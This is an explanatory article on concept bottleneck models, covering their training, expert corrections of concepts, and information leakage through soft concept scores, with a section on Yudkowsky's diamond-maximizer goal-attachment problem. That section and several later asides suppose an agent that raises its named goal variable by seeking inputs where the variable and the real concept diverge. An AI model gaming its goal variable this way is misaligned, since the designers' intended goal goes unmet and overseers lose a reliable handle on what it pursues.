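# Concept bottleneck models: information leakage and whether human-named concepts can hold an agent's goal in place

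## What is a concept bottleneck model, and why might one help to fix an agent's goal?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that reaches its output in two stages. It first estimates a set of concepts, which are properties that people have named and can label in data, such as "has a bone spur". It then computes its output from those estimates alone. The layer that holds the estimates is called a bottleneck because all the information from the input that affects the output has to pass through it. Each number in this layer corresponds to a named concept, whereas the numbers in the intermediate layers of an ordinary image classifier have no agreed meaning.

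CBMs belong to interpretable machine learning, the study of models whose workings people can follow. Their structure is also relevant to a problem in AI alignment theory, which is how to make an agent's goal refer to one particular thing in the world.

### The knee x-ray

In the standard example, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (*Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020) trained networks to grade osteoarthritis of the knee from x-rays. Their data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows people who have the disease or are at high risk of it, and included 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. Each network first predicts ten findings from the x-ray, then uses them to grade severity on a four-step scale. Radiologists had recorded these findings for the same images. Four concern bone spurs at different places on the joint, four concern sclerosis (hardened bone), and two concern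 narrowing of the space between the bones.

The model has two parts. The concept predictor, g, takes the image x and returns ten numbers, one per finding. The label predictor, f, takes those ten numbers and returns the grade, so the whole model is f(g(x)). Concept accuracy is how closely the ten numbers match the radiologists' findings, and task accuracy is how closely the final grade matches the radiologists' grade. Training requires both the findings and the grade for each image, but afterwards the model needs only the image.

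Since f receives only the ten numbers, a radiologist who thinks the network has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that number and get a new grade. This correction, called an intervention, changes a value inside the model without changing the knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might predict arthritis very well without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could make the grade more accurate, even though reducing the patient's swelling would not affect the disease.

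Some networks use concepts without having a bottleneck. One design predicts the findings as extra outputs alongside the grade, so changing "bone spur" doesn't change the grade. Another design adds a side channel, a second path from the image to the grade that isn't tied to any named concept. Correcting "bone spur" then has an uncertain effect on the grade, because the side channel may also carry information about the spur.

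Many concepts are yes-or-no questions. Koh and colleagues also trained models to tell 200 species of bird apart using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black. For each attribute, the concept predictor produces a score or a probability, say 0.83. A model with soft concepts passes 0.83 to the label predictor, while a model with hard concepts rounds it and passes 1. The unrounded number can carry more information than a yes or a no. Leakage is any information a concept variable carries beyond the true value of its concept. Task leakage is extra information about the final label, and interconcept leakage is extra information about other concepts.

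### Mutual information and complete concept sets

Definitions of leakage use mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic sees the four severity grades equally often. Before anyone looks at a knee, it takes two yes-or-no questions to pin down its grade y, so the uncertainty H(y) is 2 bits. Suppose also that every knee in the two higher grades has a bone spur and no knee in the two lower grades has one. Knowing c, whether there is a spur, cuts four possibilities to two and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between spur and grade is the difference:

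I(y; c) = H(y) − H(y | c) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

If spurs had no connection with severity, the result would be zero. An imperfect association gives a value in between, often lower than people expect. If one knee in four broke the rule on each side, the spur would carry only about 0.19 bits.

Conditional mutual information measures how much a thing adds for someone who already knows something else. Let the x-ray itself settle the grade completely. A person who knows only about the spur still has 1 bit to learn, and the image supplies it:

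I(y; x | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | x, c) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

A concept set is complete when this quantity is zero, meaning that the input holds no information about the label beyond what the concepts give. The spur alone is incomplete, but adding a second finding that separates the two grades within each pair makes the set complete. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez score completeness by dividing the information the concepts give about the label by the information the concepts and input give together. In the example, the score is one half with the spur alone and 1 with both findings. The same subtraction can express leakage. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) replace the image in the formula above with the model's soft concept value. The result measures how much the soft value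 reveals about the label to someone who already knows the true concept.

The architecture assumes that its set of concepts is complete, an assumption that can easily fail, as it did with the knee data. The usual severity scale has five grades, from 0 to 4. The Osteoarthritis Initiative recorded most of the detailed findings only for participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit, and researchers who later used the data entered zeros for everyone else. The findings therefore could not distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades, leaving a four-step scale.

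That remedy is not always available. A classifier of animals that lacks the concept "scales" will have trouble with reptiles, and nobody can merge reptiles with all other animals. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that incomplete concept sets are normal in practice, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. He adds that models whose concepts come from automatic pipelines still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks, which he takes as a sign that their concept sets are incomplete too.

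### From face recognition to a research field

The idea of deciding through named properties is older than the term "concept bottleneck model". In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) built a system to tell whether two photographs showed the same person. They trained 65 classifiers, each for one describable trait such as hair colour or eyebrow shape, and a final classifier compared the two photographs' scores. The system was 83.62% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions. This was better than all earlier methods but below the 99.20% that people achieved.

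Kumar and colleagues also observed that many cues to a person's identity are hard to describe in words, or at least in a few words. So they trained a further set of classifiers to score how closely parts of a face, such as the mouth or nose, resembled those of particular reference people. Using both sets together raised accuracy to 85.29%. In today's terms, their 65 attributes were an incomplete concept set, which they supplemented with variables that had no ordinary name.

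In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used attributes to recognise kinds of animal for which their system had no training pictures. They assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal and matched them to an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each kind. The system learned to detect the attributes from some animals and applied those detectors to others, so it could identify a new kind from a description of its attributes. A classifier that goes directly from pixels to species could not do this, because it needs examples of every species.

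End-to-end networks, which learn the whole path from input to answer with no named stage between, soon became more accurate where examples were plentiful. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) reached 99.63% accuracy on the benchmark that Kumar and colleagues had used. Their network, FaceNet, reduced each face to 128 numbers, none of which corresponded to a named concept. The comparison is uneven because the two teams followed different rules for the benchmark and FaceNet learned from 100 to 200 million face images. Still, the gap was wide enough to support a general belief that a model could have accuracy or named concepts but not both.

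Koh and colleagues challenged that belief in 2020 and gave the architecture its present name. Their method turns almost any end-to-end network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept. The results were close enough to those of ordinary networks to revive interest. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred works, with 2 published in 2020, 2 in 2021, 6 in 2022, 11 in 2023, 33 in 2024 and 50 in 2025.

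More than 80% of the papers in the survey deal only with images, and nearly all the models sort inputs into classes, so very little of this evidence comes from systems that act. Knab and colleagues also separate two steps that earlier work tended to combine: concept semantics, which is the choice of concepts and their meanings, and concept grounding, which is the learned link between a concept and patterns in the data. Labeling a unit "bone spur" specifies what it should mean, but the model has to learn the grounding in training and may learn the wrong one.

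### The diamond problem

The AI alignment theorist Yudkowsky (2015) asked in *Diamond maximizer* how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as physically possible, given practically unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky chose diamond because its amount can be defined precisely, without settling what is fair or good, as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The problem is still hard because the agent chooses actions using a learned model of the world. Its goal has to refer to something in that model, but nothing in the model marks which part represents diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes the obstacle as the lack of any general rule for getting from a program that predicts well to a statement about carbon atoms. Designers understand the agent's camera feed, but a goal defined on it would reward pictures of diamonds. They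 need goal attachment, which means making the goal refer to one particular quantity in the world and not to something that merely accompanies it.

Arbital, a website on which Yudkowsky and others wrote about alignment, also suggests a possible solution. Designers could give the agent a legible ontology, meaning that people can read the list of kinds of things and properties it uses to describe the world. They would then search the list and hope to find diamond, which might be category 803,844. A CBM appears to make this search unnecessary, because designers reserve a variable for diamond, train it on labelled examples, and define the goal in terms of it. Koh and colleagues had radiologists in mind, not agents, but one of their comparisons favours building the variable in. Recovering the concepts afterwards from the internal values of an ordinary network gave less accurate estimates than the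 bottleneck did.

For this to work, the variable must represent what it is named for. It has to respond to diamonds, not to glitter or jewellers' windows, and that response must not drift as training continues or circumstances change. The variable must also carry no other information, because an agent trying to increase it may end up increasing something other than the amount of diamond. Finally, the agent must stay competent when its view of the world passes through named variables, since a goal tied to diamonds is of little use if the agent can't make them.

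These conditions resemble the three measures by which, according to Espinosa Zarlenga, researchers usually judge such models: accuracy on the task, accuracy on the concepts, and whether supplying correct concept values improves the output. Fixing an agent's goal requires more, because a concept predictor can score well on test images by detecting something that happens to accompany the concept in those images. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and they link real alignment between variable and concept to perfect accuracy across all possible inputs. A classifier may never be given the inputs on which the variable and the concept differ, but an agent that acts to raise the variable's value has a reason to seek them out if a high reading is easier to get there than a diamond.

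Requiring each variable to carry only its named concept also conflicts with competence when the concept set is incomplete. If the task requires information that the named concepts omit, a model that passes on only their values does worse, and training for task accuracy will favour storing the missing information in any variable with room for it. Ten findings may be enough for a model that grades x-rays, but an agent that makes diamonds has to keep track of furnaces, electricity, suppliers and people, and a short list of concepts is unlikely to cover them all.

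## How are concept bottleneck models trained, and what happens when a person corrects a concept?

Training a CBM involves fitting a concept predictor g and a label predictor f to reduce errors in both the concepts and the label. In the study where they named the architecture, Koh and colleagues compared three ways to do this. The resulting models graded knees about equally well, but the effect of replacing a predicted concept with the true one differed considerably between them.

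### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example consists of an input x, its true concepts c and its true label y. Let L_C be a penalty that grows as the predicted concepts move away from the true ones, and L_Y the same kind of penalty for the label. Training searches for the f and g that minimize the sum of these penalties over all examples.

Independent training treats the parts as two separate problems:

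g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c)

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

Here f learns from the radiologists' own findings. But in use it receives g's estimates, and its training did not include the errors in them.

Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to g's output:

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

Now f can adapt to patterns in g's scores. If g tends to score bone spurs too low on one side of the joint, f can learn to give more weight to a middling score on that side.

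Joint training fits both parts at once:

f and g minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)]

In joint training, λ sets the weight of concept errors relative to label errors. Joint training also updates g, so it can move a concept value away from the truth whenever the gain on the label outweighs the concept penalty. With a very large λ, joint training approaches sequential training. When λ falls to zero, it becomes ordinary end-to-end training, and nothing ties the middle layer to the named concepts.

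### Accuracy on knees and birds

The knee models predict a grade from 0 to 3, and their error is the root mean square error, roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true grades. The bird models choose among 200 species, and their error is the share of photographs they misclassify. Their concept error is the share of the 112 attributes they get wrong. Koh and colleagues set λ to 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds, choosing the values that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high.

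| Training | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 0.175 | 0.093 |

The standard network isn't trained to predict concepts, so researchers measure its concept errors by fitting linear probes after training. These are simple models that predict the concepts from the network's internal values.

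On the knee-grading task, the bottleneck models matched or slightly beat the standard network. With about a quarter of the training data, the sequential model did as well as the standard network trained on all of it. The task favours bottleneck models because radiologists use these same findings when they assign the grade.

Koh and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which a bottleneck should help. Suppose that the concepts are a linear function of the input plus some noise, and that the label is a linear function of the concepts plus some noise. Let there be k concepts and d numbers in the input, and let σ_C² and σ_Y² be the amounts of noise in the concepts and the label. With a great deal of training data, the error that an independent bottleneck adds to the unavoidable minimum, divided by the error that a standard model adds, is at most:

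((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, label noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the bottleneck's added error is at most a tenth of the standard model's. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the limit rises to about half. The result depends on the concept set being complete.

The standard network performed best on birds. The joint model closed most of the gap, an advantage later researchers attributed largely to leakage. A concept error of 0.034 across 112 attributes comes to about four wrong attributes per photograph. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a single wrong attribute raised the species error by 25%.

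The way the bird photographs were labeled also affects nearly every later result. Crowdworkers with no expertise in birds marked the attributes and often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were marked as having black wings, every crow received that label. The "true concepts" of a photograph are therefore those of its species, even where the individual bird looks different.

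### Overwriting a concept

In the first intervention experiments, a program, rather than a radiologist, made the corrections. It replaced g's estimate of a finding with the recorded value and ran f again. For knees, Koh and colleagues ranked the ten findings by how much correcting each one improved the grades on a separate set of x-rays. They then corrected the top finding, the top two, and so on. Correcting two findings cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

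Most of the recorded findings came from one radiologist, while at least two graded each x-ray. Koh and colleagues therefore suggested that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said that only careful studies with people could show whether this was true.

The independent model was slightly worse than the other two before any correction and better than both once all ten findings were correct. This is because its label predictor was trained on true values, which full correction supplies. The other two models' label predictors were trained on g's estimates, which are distributed differently.

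Koh and colleagues trained one joint model on knee X-rays with λ = 0.01, so concept errors added almost nothing to the training loss. Its grades became slightly less accurate when it received the true findings. The label predictor had learned to use concept values that g had adapted to predicting the grade, and the radiologists' values did not follow the same encoding. Such a model can grade knees well even if its "bone spur" variable represents something else, so high task accuracy does not show that the concepts match their labels. If designers defined a goal using that variable, the goal would refer to whatever quantity the variable had come to represent in training.

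Accurate concept predictions don't guarantee that corrections will help. The joint bird model had the lowest concept error of the three, yet correcting its concepts did not improve its accuracy. This may be partly because the model passes f a raw score that can be any positive or negative number, so no value obviously stands for "yes". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "yes" and the 5th for "no". When they retrained the model to pass on probabilities, corrections worked better, but the error before correction rose from 0.199 to 0.224. On the knee task, replacing f with a simpler linear model left accuracy before correction about the same but made corrections less effective, and they could not explain why.

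Like the earlier correction for swelling, these interventions change the model, not the knee, and they bypass the concept predictor, g. If putting in the true value for "bone spur" makes the predicted grade more accurate, then f uses that variable roughly as its name suggests. The improvement is not evidence of what g detects in the image. But an agent with a goal over the variable would act on the world, and so would raise the variable's value through g.

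### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

Changing the photographs themselves tests the concept predictor. Koh and colleagues cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background. In the training pictures, each species always appeared against the same kind of background, so every robin might be against the sky. In the test pictures, they changed which background went with each species, so the robins might all be on grassy plains. A network that had learned to recognise species by their backgrounds would fail on the test pictures.

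The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the independent and joint bottleneck models and 49.6% for the sequential model. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. In training, each species appears against only one background, but many species have black wings, so the attribute "black wings" appears against many backgrounds and no single background predicts it well.

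They call this a toy experiment and say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. The protection was also partial, since the bottleneck models still misidentified nearly half the birds, and their concept error was about 0.07, twice their error on ordinary photographs. The explanation also suggests that the protection would fail if the training pictures showed diamonds only in jewellers' windows, because the concept "diamond" would then be as closely tied to its background as the robin was to the sky.

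### Choosing which concepts to correct

Expert time is expensive, and nobody wants to check 112 attributes for each bird. Koh and colleagues used one fixed order for every knee and a random order for birds. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the choice depend on the image. Their method, CooP, gives every unchecked concept a score and asks a person about the highest:

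score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

Uncertainty is how unsure g is about the concept, and influence is how much the answer is likely to change the predicted label. The cost can vary between concepts. For chest x-rays, Chauhan and colleagues consulted specialists and set it at 1 for findings that are very easy to label, 3 for moderately difficult ones and 10 for very difficult ones. The weights α, β and γ are chosen using a small set of examples held back from training. For one bird, a fixed order selected the bill shape and wing colour, which were visible in the picture, while CooP selected the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the folded wings. With five questions per image, CooP's accuracy was 5 to 10% higher than that of competing methods.

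Shin and colleagues compared six ways of choosing which concept to correct next. On birds, halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when they started with the concepts that the concept predictor g was least sure of. On a set of skin images, picking the concept whose correction would change the prediction most worked better, though the advantage over random choice was smaller than on birds. The training scheme also mattered, since one criterion did well with independent training but worse than random choice with sequential or joint training.

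Later methods try to gain more accuracy from each concept a person checks. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, train small decision trees to imitate the label predictor. The branches an image follows determine which combinations of up to three concepts a person is asked to check. On the birds with changed backgrounds, checking seven combinations gave the trees an accuracy that a linear label predictor reached only after thirty. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) orders the concepts in advance so that the most informative come first and near-duplicates come late. On photographs of celebrities' faces, correcting three concepts gave almost perfect accuracy, and correcting the other 37 added little. Models that represent how concepts depend on one another, such as the one in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026),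 can use one corrected concept to update the rest.

Most of these experiments assume that the person correcting the concepts is always right, which makes correction look more effective. The bird data add to this effect because the "true" attributes are those of the species, so correcting all of them nearly gives the model the answer. Shin and colleagues found that correcting every concept reduced the error to zero on the bird data but left it at about 29% on the skin images.

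They also found a problem with entering "no" for any attribute that the photograph does not show, a common practice that the original bird experiments had followed. Under this rule, a black tern whose wings are out of sight is recorded as not having black wings. When they applied the rule to photographs in which the model already had every concept right, the error rose to more than seven times its starting value.

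### When true values make the answer worse

Shin and colleagues found a failure similar to that of the joint knee model with a small λ. On the skin images, correcting concepts to their true values raised the error of sequential and joint models, whichever criterion was used to choose the concepts. The cause is hard to identify with real data because nobody knows which concepts are missing or mislabelled.

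Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, avoided this problem by using synthetic data. Their models sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types, and a known rule determines the type from the robot's body parts. A standard network reached 88% accuracy. A CBM with exactly the concepts in the rule reached 84.5% without corrections and 92.0% after full correction, so here correcting the concepts made the CBM more accurate than the standard network.

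The second concept set was one a person might compile from a limited sample of robots. It replaced the general concept of a pointed or flat foot with six specific foot shapes. Four other shapes appeared only in the test, on 40% of the robots. With this set, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%, still below the standard network. The fully corrected model was right on 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 92% of the others. All six foot concepts were false for the robots with unfamiliar feet, and a correction could not add a concept that was missing from the set.

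In a third case, an automatic image-labelling system supplied the concept labels, a popular way to avoid the expense of human ones. Correcting every concept lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, close to chance. To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" the model with its own answers, rounding each soft value to yes or no. This changed none of the concept answers, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model had been relying on leakage, here the information in the exact scores that rounding removes. The researchers saw the same drop on two real datasets.

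Bottlenecks did much better on a task where the concepts were complete and the rule simple. The task was to judge from computer-generated images whether Sudoku grids were valid, with 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The models could leave uncertain grids to a person, but had to be right on 99% of those they judged. Without corrections, the CBM judged about 80% of the grids and the standard network under 3%.

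Even a small error rate per concept can leave many grids with at least one mistake. If each of a grid's 27 concept judgements has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 24% of grids contain a mistake. At 3%, about 56% do. When Skirzyński and colleagues blurred the pictures, each concept became only a few points less accurate, but the share of grids with a mistake rose from a quarter to more than half.

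Other recent work tries to ensure that corrections help. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), a training penalty limits the extra information that concepts carry, and accuracy rises steadily with each correction. Models with hard concepts also end up accurate after many corrections, but they start less accurate and improve slowly at first. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model with a side channel passes 90% accuracy on birds after every concept is corrected, even with a deliberately incomplete list of attributes.

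Side channels can also make a model less accurate on damaged images, even after a person corrects every concept. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added speckled noise to test images. After full correction, a plain CBM was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because f received only fixed values that did not depend on the image. Several models with side channels stayed less accurate on the noisy images because the damaged information still reached f.

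Researchers have also made the tests more demanding. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) enters deliberately wrong concept values as well as right ones. If a model relies on its concepts, right values should make its predictions better and wrong values should make them worse. Both will have less effect on a model that uses information from elsewhere. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a control that applies the corrections to the wrong units. This changes the same number of units but breaks the link between name and unit. The comparison indicates that the benefit of correction depends on that link.

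### People at the controls

Real users correct much less than the simulations assume. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants made two or three corrections on average. Most of these made the concept values more accurate, but people mostly adjusted concepts that the models' answers did not depend on.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two larger studies with 705 people in all. Each person judged ten items, either emails that might be fraudulent or photographs of two similar kinds of sparrow. Some worked alone. Others saw the model's answer by itself, with its concepts, or with concepts they could change. The model was right on eight of the ten items.

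On sparrows, people working alone were right 73% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer scored 79%, those who also saw the concepts 82%, and those who could change the concepts 83%. The differences between the three assisted groups were too small to rule out chance. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. The rest scored 86%, which was reliably better than seeing the answer alone. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts and only 5% of the right ones.

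In the email study, changing concepts did not improve accuracy. Bogani and colleagues suggest that corrections help most when the task is hard for the user and the concepts are easy to see. A striped chest is visible in a photograph, but whether an email creates "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion. In both studies, people who had changed concepts rated the model's ability to outperform a novice lower than people who had seen only its answers did. The researchers think the first group may have trusted the model less because they saw its mistakes about concepts.

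## How does extra information get through variables with human names?

One of the cartoon-robot models relied on information in its exact concept scores that rounding removed. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) worked out several ways this can happen in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They used handwritten digits and small artificial datasets to control how the concepts related to the label.

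### Scores that measure distance

In one experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, as odd or even. The model's two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The true value of both concepts was therefore "no" for every image, and a prediction based only on those values would be right 50% of the time.

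The model was trained sequentially, so the concept predictor learned the two concepts without information about odd and even. The label predictor still classified 69% of the test images correctly.

This is possible because the scores vary even though the correct answer is always the same. A concept predictor learns a boundary between inputs that have the concept and inputs that lack it, and its score depends on how far an input lies from that boundary. Two images can both be clearly "not a 4" and still score 0.01 and 0.002. Because the network in this experiment never saw a 4, the difference reflects where each image lies among the other images, not a learned resemblance to a 4.

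Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, reproduced the effect with points on a plane. They placed four clusters of points so that knowing the concept did not help predict the label. The table shows the centre of each cluster and its scores under the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where t is the distance from the boundary. The steepness of the curve is illustrative.

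| Distance from boundary | True concept | Label | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | no | A | 0.12 |
| −1 | no | B | 0.27 |
| 1 | yes | A | 0.73 |
| 2 | yes | B | 0.88 |

A yes or no answer leaves labels A and B equally likely. The soft score gives each cluster its own value, so a label predictor can learn that 0.12 and 0.73 go with A, and 0.27 and 0.88 with B. Soft scores gave 86% accuracy and rounded ones 50% in the experiment, where the clusters were spread out and overlapped somewhat. When every point lay on the "no" side, as in the digit experiment, accuracy was 98% with soft scores and 47% with rounded ones. Lockhart and colleagues repeated the digit experiment without 3s and 4s and got 67% with soft scores and 51% with rounded ones.

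An agent with the goal of raising this concept's score would prefer the cluster at 0.88 in the table to the one at 0.73, even though the concept is equally true of both.

To see which features of the digits the scores preserved, Mahinpei and colleagues found the direction along which the images vary most and measured each image's position on it. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with that position, and the "is a 5" score −0.67. The position alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy, so the two scores contained some of the information useful for that prediction.

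A concept's usefulness to the model is therefore poor evidence that the concept is related to the label. A predicted probability of "increased tremors" can help a network diagnose Parkinson's disease even if tremors and the disease are unrelated in the data. In another artificial dataset, with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts, a network given the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. A network given the soft scores reached 95.9%, and one given the input features directly reached 99.3%. Someone who saw only the last two figures might conclude that the concepts explained nearly everything about the label. When Mahinpei and colleagues squeezed the scores into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy with the soft scores fell to 89.5%, although the concepts and labels had not changed.

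### A missing concept

The concept predictor in the digit experiment was not trained to improve label prediction. Joint training optimizes the concept predictor for label accuracy as well, and the effect is strongest when predicting the label requires a concept that nobody has named.

To study this, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers, x, y and z, each as likely to be positive as negative. The model receives seven functions of these numbers, such as sin(x) + x, and has to predict whether at least two of the three numbers are positive. The label depends equally on all three, but the model's only concepts are "x is positive" and "y is positive".

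They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The best AUC that the two true concepts allow can be worked out by counting how many of them are true:

- In a quarter of cases neither is true, and the label is always "no".
- In a quarter of cases both are true, and the label is always "yes".
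- In the remaining half exactly one is true, and the label depends on z, so it is "yes" half the time.

Half of all "yes" cases therefore have a count of two and half have a count of one. Half of all "no" cases have a count of zero and half have a count of one. A "yes" case and a "no" case tie only when both have a count of one, which happens in ½ × ½ = ¼ of pairs. In the other three quarters the "yes" case ranks higher:

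AUC = ¾ + ½ × ¼ = 0.875

A network that Mahinpei and colleagues trained on the two true concepts reached 75% accuracy, the most that the two concepts allow. The paper mistakenly puts this limit at about 83%. The jointly trained CBM had the same two concepts and reached an AUC of 0.999.

It must have received information about z through the two named variables, because there was no other route. Ranking the cases by the "x is positive" variable predicted whether z was positive with an AUC of 0.75, and ranking them by the "y is positive" variable gave 0.74. Since x, y and z are independent, variables that carried information only about their own concepts would have scored 0.5. Both variables still predicted their own concepts very well, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, so a check of concept accuracy would hardly have revealed the problem.

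A simple code shows how one variable can carry two facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "x is positive" variable takes these values:

| | z positive | z negative |
|---|---|---|
| x positive | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| x negative | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Rounding the value always gives the correct x, and the exact value also determines z. Yet the AUC for z is only 0.75, because 0.3 ranks below 0.7. A moderate AUC is therefore compatible with complete information about z, although the match with the measured figure doesn't show that the network used this code.

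Joint training favours such codes because they add little to the total penalty. We can measure the penalty for a prediction in bits, as −log₂ of the probability the model gave the true answer. The code gives the truth about x a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.7 the other half, so its average penalty is 0.33 bits. Mahinpei and colleagues found that weighting the concept penalty by λ = 0.1 generally gave the best balance between concepts and label. With that weight, the code adds 0.033 bits to the total. Without z, the label is a coin toss in half the cases, which adds 0.5 bits on average. Storing z removes that penalty, which is about fifteen times what the code adds.

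A larger λ penalises the code more heavily, but the model can keep using it by moving the values closer to the truth, say to 0.99 and 0.98, as long as the label predictor can still tell them apart. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that leakage fell as they raised λ but levelled off above zero. When λ was roughly 10 or more, the models often learned the task badly or leaked more again.

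In the invented code, an agent whose goal is to raise "x is positive" would do better with z positive than with z negative, since 0.9 is higher than 0.7. Its designers would have named x but given the agent a goal partly about z.

Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the biopsy contains any information about spread, joint training can store it in the "aggressiveness" variable. A doctor who corrects that variable then also changes the information about spread that the model uses.

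Researchers removed concepts from several datasets and compared 15 pairs of models with complete and incomplete concept sets. In 14 of the pairs, the incomplete set produced more leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models which limit task leakage, such as independently trained ones, lose more accuracy when concepts are missing.

Leakage can also rise when the concept set is complete but the label predictor is too simple. Many CBMs use a linear label predictor because people can read its weights. It multiplies each concept value by a fixed weight and adds the results, so it can't represent a rule like "exactly one of these two findings is present". The concept predictor can compensate by putting part of the answer into the concept values. When Parisini and colleagues gave models with linear label predictors a nonlinear task, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons, and strong concept supervision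 generally did not offset the increase.

Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using the extra information as a clue to what the concepts are missing. In their example, shoppers buy small apples and acidic grapefruit. About half of each fruit sells, so "is an apple" and "is a grapefruit" don't help predict sales. If soft scores predict sales much better than hard ones, an expert has a reason to look for better concepts, and could replace these two with "is a small apple" and "is an acidic grapefruit", which predict sales perfectly.

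### Many concepts at once

Rounding removes the distances, which is why accuracy in the digit experiment fell back to chance with hard concepts. But with enough concepts, the yes-or-no answers together can still describe the input in detail.

Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with meaningless concepts. They took 784-pixel images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. For each concept, they gave every pixel a random weight, added up the weighted brightness, and called the concept true if the total was below a random threshold. Each concept therefore divides the space of possible images in two along a flat boundary called a hyperplane. They then used these concepts to predict whether each digit was odd or even.

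| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network working directly from the pixels reached 99%. The hard concepts levelled off at about 78%, perhaps because all the random weights were positive, so every total mostly measured how much ink the digit had. A 0 or a 6 usually has more ink than a 1 or a 7.

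*Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations* (Plan and Vershynin, 2011) gives the mathematics behind this effect for hyperplanes that face in all directions. If two points on a circle are 30 degrees apart, a line drawn through the centre at a random angle separates them with probability 30/180, or one in six. After many lines, the share that separate the points closely estimates the angle between them. The same is true in higher dimensions, so a long enough list of yes-or-no answers about which side of each hyperplane a point is on preserves the distances between all the points in a set. The number of hyperplanes needed depends on the set's effective dimension, which can be much smaller than its number of coordinates. Images of digits have 784 coordinates but vary in far fewer ways, so a modest number of answers can preserve much of the information about the distances between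 them.

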